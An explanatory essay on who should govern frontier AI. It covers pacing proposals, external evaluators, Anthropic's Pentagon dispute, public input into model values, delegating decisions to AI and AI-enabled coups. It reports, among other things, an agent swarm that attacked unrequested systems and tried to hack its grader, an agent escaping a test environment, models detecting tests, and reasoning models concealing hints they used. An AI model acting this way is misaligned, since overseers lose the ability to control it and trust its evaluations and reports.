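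The comparison is even less informative about expert bodies within democracies. Britain counts as a democracy in all these datasets, with or without its Climate Change Committee, so averages across political systems can't show whether the committee helped.

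## Who should set the pace of AI development

Comparisons between countries are even less useful for AI, because nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese, and so far they have mostly set their own pace. In 2026 the heads of two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for limits. Their proposals differ on who would enforce them, and critics doubt that AI companies should design the rules.

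### Are legislatures too slow?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei accepts that governments often have good reason to move slowly, because their powers are grave. But he fears that AI could go from being an amusing toy to matching the best human minds before Congress acts.

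Legislatures can be quick when their members agree. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of about 2 trillion dollars two weeks after the president declared an emergency over COVID-19. AI laws have been slower, and some of the delay was deliberate, since some AI companies advised waiting. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst dangers would take, so Anthropic saw a high risk that strict laws would miss them and create pointless paperwork. It settled on supporting laws that would make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, which may have been wise.

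A legislature can also prepare for fast change by giving an agency standing powers. Amodei's proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Government inspectors or licensed private firms would test the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make the testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

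One of Paul Tucker's criteria for an independent agency is whether its tools work. The comparison between AI and aircraft is weak on this point. Engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, but AI models can often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous model might pass.

Someone also has to decide how much danger is too much. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Under that rule, a model likely to kill 40 people could stay in use, although no aviation regulator would knowingly certify an aircraft that dangerous.

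### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well as submit to tests, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

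His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who would check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

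The later steps depend on the first, because rivals have little reason to trust one another's promises if nobody can check them. The second step also needs help from governments, since competition law can forbid rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

Slowing down is useful only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or launch cyberattacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger. He also says the delay would give society more time to deliberate, although all three steps are for companies, evaluators and governments to carry out.

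### A speed limit in law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what the law would do:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
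- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the whole industry.

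Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, points out that this would come close to requiring a licence to train a model. In September Amodei had suggested setting the pace either by capping the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities or by blocking any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. But a cap would probably be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips, while blocking models would require a reliable test for every dangerous ability.

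The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Suppose the first model in a series takes 100 days to build, and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. Ten models would take about 446 days, and the last would take about 13.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Nine of these waits between the ten models would lengthen the series from about 446 days to about 572. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Waits of 90 days would lengthen the series to about 1,256 days, nearly three times the original. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

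Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, and nine 90-day waits add up to more than two years. So under a strict speed limit, the United States would probably lose its lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei proposes stopping shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocking its remote access to data centres, and protecting companies' secrets. If those measures failed, voters would have to choose between a slower pace and staying ahead.

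### OpenAI's limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's outline. Constantin reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

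Amodei wants Congress to act and wants an agency that can stop a training run, but Altman and Brockman's essay gives the government no role in enforcement. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed OpenAI's "evolving limits" as a fancy way of saying there are none. His criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent decides when a limit may rise. OpenAI also says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies might reduce that competition, which is another reason they should not write it alone.

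A framework OpenAI published in June would give government a larger role by strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating what each one requires first. For instance, a government can't usefully require tests for severe risks until somebody has developed tests that work and trained people to run them.

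### What METR could not publish

Anthropic has already let outsiders review some of its internal data. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked there from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

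METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times with other developers' models included. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

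Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

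Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on what a company leaves out. The report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller private version acknowledged that the pace might have more than doubled. A legislator who read only the public version would not have known of that possibility. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

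A regulator could demand the full evidence by law and keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do. Voters would still have to trust the regulator's account of the evidence, but they could vote out the politicians responsible for the regulator.

### Would the evaluators stay independent?

Embedded evaluators depend on the companies for access. In response to Amodei's comparison with banking, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply to the company they are checking, but if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in its success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting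 firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed.

METR published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed, which is some evidence of independence. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and evaluators who know this may become more careful about what they say.

Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and the November one, which Karpf had not yet seen, says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. Legal authority does not guarantee that evaluators will be independent, either. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

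Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would avoid waiting for a new law, but the president can now dismiss the commission's members at will, and could probably do the same to the heads of a new AI agency. If that agency could stop training runs, a president could use it to punish companies he disliked, so the safeguards against political favouritism that Amodei asks for are very important.

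### Whether to build it at all

All these proposals assume that companies will keep building more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic process for such an important technology would begin by deciding whether to build it. Lovely says that nobody voted for machines designed to replace human workers, and that no public would vote for them. In Lovely's account, companies invite people to suggest changes to the technology but never ask them whether it should exist.

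Lovely also points to the timing. In September Amodei told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, but said it would be "the work of years". Elsewhere he has written that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2027. If both estimates are right, oversight would come after most of the important decisions had been made.

Countries seldom vote on whether to allow an invention, and there was no referendum on the car, for example. Congress could have banned frontier AI and has chosen not to, but its inaction is weak evidence of consent if, as Amodei argues, it cannot keep up with the technology. The case for asking the public first is also much stronger when a company warns that its product might threaten humanity, which companies rarely do.

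Amodei answers that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose great benefits. These are good arguments to put to voters, but they are not reasons for a company to decide before voters have heard them. A public vote would have limits too, since Americans could stop only their own companies.

### What Americans say about the pace

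Lovely's prediction of how people would vote goes further than the polls. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken in the same month. Sixty-four per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was developing too quickly.

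Even impatient voters might want to slow AI, because a slowdown, unlike a carbon tax, can benefit them immediately. A translator who fears for her job gains from a slowdown now, while what she gives up, perhaps a medicine that arrives three years late, is distant and hard to notice.

The polls can't show how many people reason this way. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. The worry about models acting on their own suggests that people are concerned about more than jobs. Pollsters could test patience better by asking whether people would accept a specific sacrifice, such as slower economic growth or a delayed cancer drug, in return for a lower risk of disaster.

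AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of adults. The public was also much more likely to expect job losses. Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it. Still, most experts, like most of the public, worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Taking votes away from less informed people would therefore probably change little on that point.

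### Did AI move votes in 2026?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

But the Democrats' victory alone is weak evidence that AI changed votes. The president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives at nearly every midterm since the Second World War. In the AP-NORC poll a few weeks before the vote, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters who see almost no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to switch because of it.

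The results for governor are more suggestive, because data centres are a local issue on which candidates took clear positions. But people may dislike a data centre for raising their electricity bills without having a view on how capable AI should become. Amodei thinks this hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. Surveys of the same people's views on AI and voting choices, before and after the campaign, could test both explanations.

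### What binds developers now

States have done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

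Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency laws. They help outsiders see what companies are doing but do much less to slow the companies down. California lets each company write its own plan, so a company can avoid violations by promising little. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, and for the smallest of these the maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

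The federal government has mostly resisted such rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but states kept passing them. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states could usually exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation in 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects Trump to veto it.

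That leaves promises, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed and which encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators. Some companies have voluntarily made real sacrifices. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. But it describes these steps as experiments and could legally end them at any time. Its 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require, and its shareholders may become less patient if a competitor pulls ahead.

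### A global citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, say they want ordinary people from around the world to help set the pace. They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials defend the first race by pointing to the second, saying that China will win if they slow down.

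Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, only if everyone helps. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so they chase hares only if they doubt that the others will help. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance more than coercion.

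Suppose six companies are deciding whether to slow down. If all of them do, each gets 10. A company that races gets 6 whatever the others do, and one that slows down while any other races gets nothing. Slowing down is worthwhile only if a company thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all five rivals will do the same. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the company races. If inspections raise each rival's chance to 95 per cent, the chance that all five slow down rises to 77 per cent, so the company slows down too.

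Rivals in AI development need inspections and an observer they all trust to be sure of what the others are doing. Evaluators that AI companies bring in, and who apply those companies' own standards, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

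The argument depends on nobody preferring to race alone. Suppose that a company gained 12 by racing while all the others slowed down. Trusting the others would then give it a reason to race, and inspections that made them more reliable would increase the temptation. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous will probably see the situation as a stag hunt, because a lead is worth little if it ends in disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see the lead as worth winning. Parekh recalls that within days of Amodei's September essay, Washington was calling the whole thing a hoax. Getting players who think that way to slow down requires penalties as well as assurance that others will do the same.

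An assembly could not impose penalties itself, because it would have no police, courts or control over the supply of chips. Governments would have to act on its findings, and they might not want to. A global assembly of 200 people that matched the world's population by nationality would have about 35 Indian members, 34 Chinese and 8 American. Congress would be unlikely to let such a body restrain American companies, and Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their own government. A global assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented its conclusions to the United Nations climate conference in 2021, but no government had to follow them.

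Secrecy would also be a problem. The evidence most likely to convince China that an American company had slowed down might also show China how to catch up. Anthropic kept this sort of information out of METR's report. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem by designing equipment that confirms whether an object is a warhead without revealing how the warhead works. AI inspectors would need something comparable, and members of the assembly would have to trust a result they could not examine.

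An assembly would be better suited to deciding what the inspectors should look for. Evaluators can estimate the chance that a model will escape human control, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is acceptable in return for faster medical progress. A national assembly could consider that question without waiting for an agreement with China, and Congress could use the assembly's answer to set the threshold at which an agency must stop a training run. Lovely raises the possibility of a citizens' assembly or a referendum on whether to allow recursive self-improvement at all.

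## Who should decide how AI is used and what it values

AI companies now make most of the decisions about what people may do with AI models and how the models should behave when people disagree about right and wrong. In November 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman to make these decisions. "No one. Honestly, no one," he answered, adding that this made him deeply uncomfortable (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, Amodei refused to leave two such decisions to an elected government.

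### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

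President Trump had already ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might change its mind. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode and said it had no remote "kill switch".

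Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and in August set aside the designation made under the narrower law. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

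In April, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 25 September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to prevent it from functioning, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

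Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "manipulate" to cover sabotage and deception, because the word appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

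### What an election authorises

The judges were interpreting procurement and free speech law, so they did not settle who should set limits on military AI. The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Missile makers do not choose targets, and commanders cannot plan an operation if a supplier might object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

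Anthropic's two limits need different defences. It said Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons. That is mostly a factual claim, and the maker of a product usually knows its faults best. Amodei has even said that such weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy. The limit on surveillance depends much more on values, over which an AI company has no special authority. But elections do not give officials unlimited authority either. Christiano thinks majorities lose their authority when they violate basic rights. A government that watches its critics closely enough can also weaken the elections that gave it power.

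Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's terms would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do. However, "lawful" covers more than many people would expect. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. The officials who want to use the data are also the first to judge whether the law allows it.

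A company can refuse to sell something without ruling over the buyer. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought another company's model without harming anyone's democratic rights. Punishing Anthropic through its other customers is much harder to justify. The case for letting a company refuse is weaker if it has no close rival, because its refusal then amounts to a veto over national defence. Congress could avoid this problem by deciding which uses to allow and binding both the Pentagon and every supplier, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would make the final decision.

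When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he suggested joint oversight by democracies. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. Suppose each of five democracies has a 10 per cent chance of electing a leader who would abuse AI. If three of the five must approve any use, the chance that such leaders control the decision is under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one country decides alone. This assumes the elections are independent, but the same economic crisis or political movement can affect all five countries.

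Joint control would also reduce the influence of each country's voters. Lovely doubts that Amodei would ever accept a fully subordinate position, and asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

### Should experts or the public choose a model's values?

Military contracts concern a few uses of AI, while the values that companies train into their models affect everyone who uses them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of making a model follow certain values from the problem of choosing them. Epistocratic approaches base the choice on moral theories or leave it to recognised experts in ethics, and democratic approaches leave it to the people the model affects. The training method does not determine who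 chooses. In constitutional AI, for instance, a company trains a model on a written list of principles, which either philosophers or the public could write.

Reasonable people disagree too deeply about values for a company to prove that its own are correct. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify the choice of an AI's values by giving everyone a say instead.

Some people who want the public to decide expect better results. People may know what is good for them, and Condorcet's theorem may favour a large group's judgement. Steingrüber and Baum reply that the same theorem could support a vote by a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so people who doubt that there is one can't easily rely on it.

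Others object to coercion. Suppose your AI assistant won't buy meat because its makers think eating meat is wrong. To turn this into an argument for democracy, Steingrüber and Baum say, one has to establish four things:

1. A company can coerce people through the values it gives a model.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An epistocratic process could not prevent or justify it.

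Whether the first claim is true depends on what alternatives people have. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers, because they can shop elsewhere. Similarly, the assistant would coerce you only if you could hardly shop without it. Competition between differently trained models could therefore prevent coercion without a vote. But competition is a good solution only when a choice mainly affects the user. If nine companies' models refuse to help make a deadly virus and a tenth company's model helps, the nine refusals protect nobody. Dangers to other people therefore require a common rule and an authority that can impose it.

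A troubling objection to the third claim is that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to guide a model. A less troubling one is that every vote needs rules, which some people may reject. Every parliament has this problem, so it is hardly special to AI.

Experts might answer the fourth claim with a formal method for handling moral uncertainty, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. They score an action under each moral view, multiply each score by the chance that the view is right, and add up the results. Suppose they see a 30 per cent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, which they score at −100, and a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless, which they score at 10. The total is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, so the assistant refuses to buy meat, although the experts think buying it is probably harmless. If they had scored the wrong at −20, the total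 would be +1 and the assistant would buy it. The method is consistent, but people can still disagree about which scores and probabilities to use, and a shopper can still ask Estlund's question about what gives the experts the right to choose them.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input, and preventing any one AI system, or many systems with the same values, from dominating the market.

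Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that even a perfectly benevolent model could provoke a backlash if people do not accept the company's right to set the model's rules. Copying public institutions has limits as a remedy. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech in the first place. Abiri recommends making the important rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms and guaranteeing an impartial review. The warning is about how people will react and does not establish who has a right to decide.

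### What about 1,000 Americans wanted

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to help write an AI model's principles. "Collective Constitutional AI" (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most people did not vote on most of the statements. Polis does not let people reply to one another, so the exercise involved much less discussion than a citizens' assembly.

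The platform sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. Polis measures this shared support by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 75 per cent support in each group scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. One with 95 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other has the same average but scores 0.52. The method finds common ground, but it also removes many of the questions that people most need a fair way to decide, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

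About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, reflected similar political views, and were rated similarly helpful and harmless by people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

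This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model less capable. It is much weaker evidence that the public can settle moral disputes, because the organisers left out the most divisive statements. The participants were also all American, while people use Claude around the world.

The experiment did not bind Anthropic. The company later added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Lovely compares such exercises to market research, because companies decide whether and how to use the answers. Lovely also quotes Amodei, who suggested in February 2026 that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now because legislatures are so slow. That is a poor reason to exclude citizens' assemblies, since the French climate convention finished its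 work in under nine months.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong aim. He thinks the case for it is weak, and that participation uses scarce resources and is a poor response to the injustices that motivate it. If a company's hiring software discriminates against women, for example, enforcing anti-discrimination law would probably help them more than inviting them to comment on the software's design. Himmelreich would rather make the public bodies that carry out and enforce policy more democratic.

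His argument is persuasive for hiring software, which existing laws already cover. It is less helpful for a model's moral outlook, because no US agency has authority over that, and many people would fear one that did. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives the state control of a model's values without giving citizens an equal say in them. A democratic government could also misuse this power, for instance by training models to praise its record before an election.

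### Should AI decide for itself?

The debate over AI's values assumes that people will choose them and AI will follow. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. They reason that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, insisting on human control leads to avoidable deaths and may be unethical. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less or not at all once statistics show the cars are safer.

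The argument works best when people agree on what counts as a better decision. Suppose an AI system takes over a region's ambulance dispatch and deaths fall from 100 a year to 80. Few people would want the old system back. The AI then recommends moving an ambulance from a village to the city, which would save ten more people in the city but lead to four more deaths in the countryside. Total deaths would fall again, but the villagers can reasonably ask why the total is all that matters. That question can't be settled by pointing to the lives the AI has saved, and someone the villagers can hold responsible should have to answer it.

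Rival executives rejected ceding control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei, whom Mills had quoted as favouring AI control in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report, which also included an earlier remark by Amodei that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

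Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. The complaint is partly fair, because every leading AI company sells products that do more and more without supervision. But his distinction is less clear in government. Drafting a regulation is a task, but if officials approve every draft because they can no longer follow the reasoning, the AI is in practice governing without anyone having voted for that. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that people will stop understanding the financial and political systems that run their lives.

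### Rules for delegating to AI

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue aims of their own. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the American law that controls these agencies to suggest how people might delegate to AI:

- Each delegation should be for a limited purpose, with a clear principle to follow. Congress must give agencies an "intelligible principle" and speak explicitly if it wants them to decide major questions.
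- People might keep some decisions for themselves, or allow AI to help only under close instruction. Caputo's examples are critical risk thresholds and military use of autonomous AI.
- AI should follow set procedures and give its true reasons, as courts require agencies to do. Judges can check whether an agency considered the evidence even if they can't judge the science.
- The public should be able to comment before a decision, and the AI should have to respond.

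Within such limits, Caputo thinks it can be sensible to rely on an AI's greater competence. For example, an AI system could research when a model becomes risky enough to need full safety tests and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers suggests that, as a further precaution, an AI should not have the final word on the limits of its own authority.

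The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to enforce. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave AI models hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint changed its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to examine an AI's inner workings more closely than anyone can examine an official's mind, which would make the requirement easier to enforce for AI than for people.

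Human approval also takes time. If an AI drafts 1,000 rules a day and checking each takes an hour, the government needs 125 people working eight-hour days to check them all. It could check a random sample or let AI do less, but asking a few officials to sign everything would provide very little oversight.

### When rulers no longer need people to obey

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and it ended within hours.

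Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this kind of protection. Even dictators have always needed many people to fight, administer and police for them, and those people can refuse. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. A small group could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

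Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If one refusal is enough to stop the coup, its chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders and all respond in the same way, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, and a coup can survive one refusal, so the true difference would be smaller. But copies of one model still provide much less protection than 20 people who decide independently.

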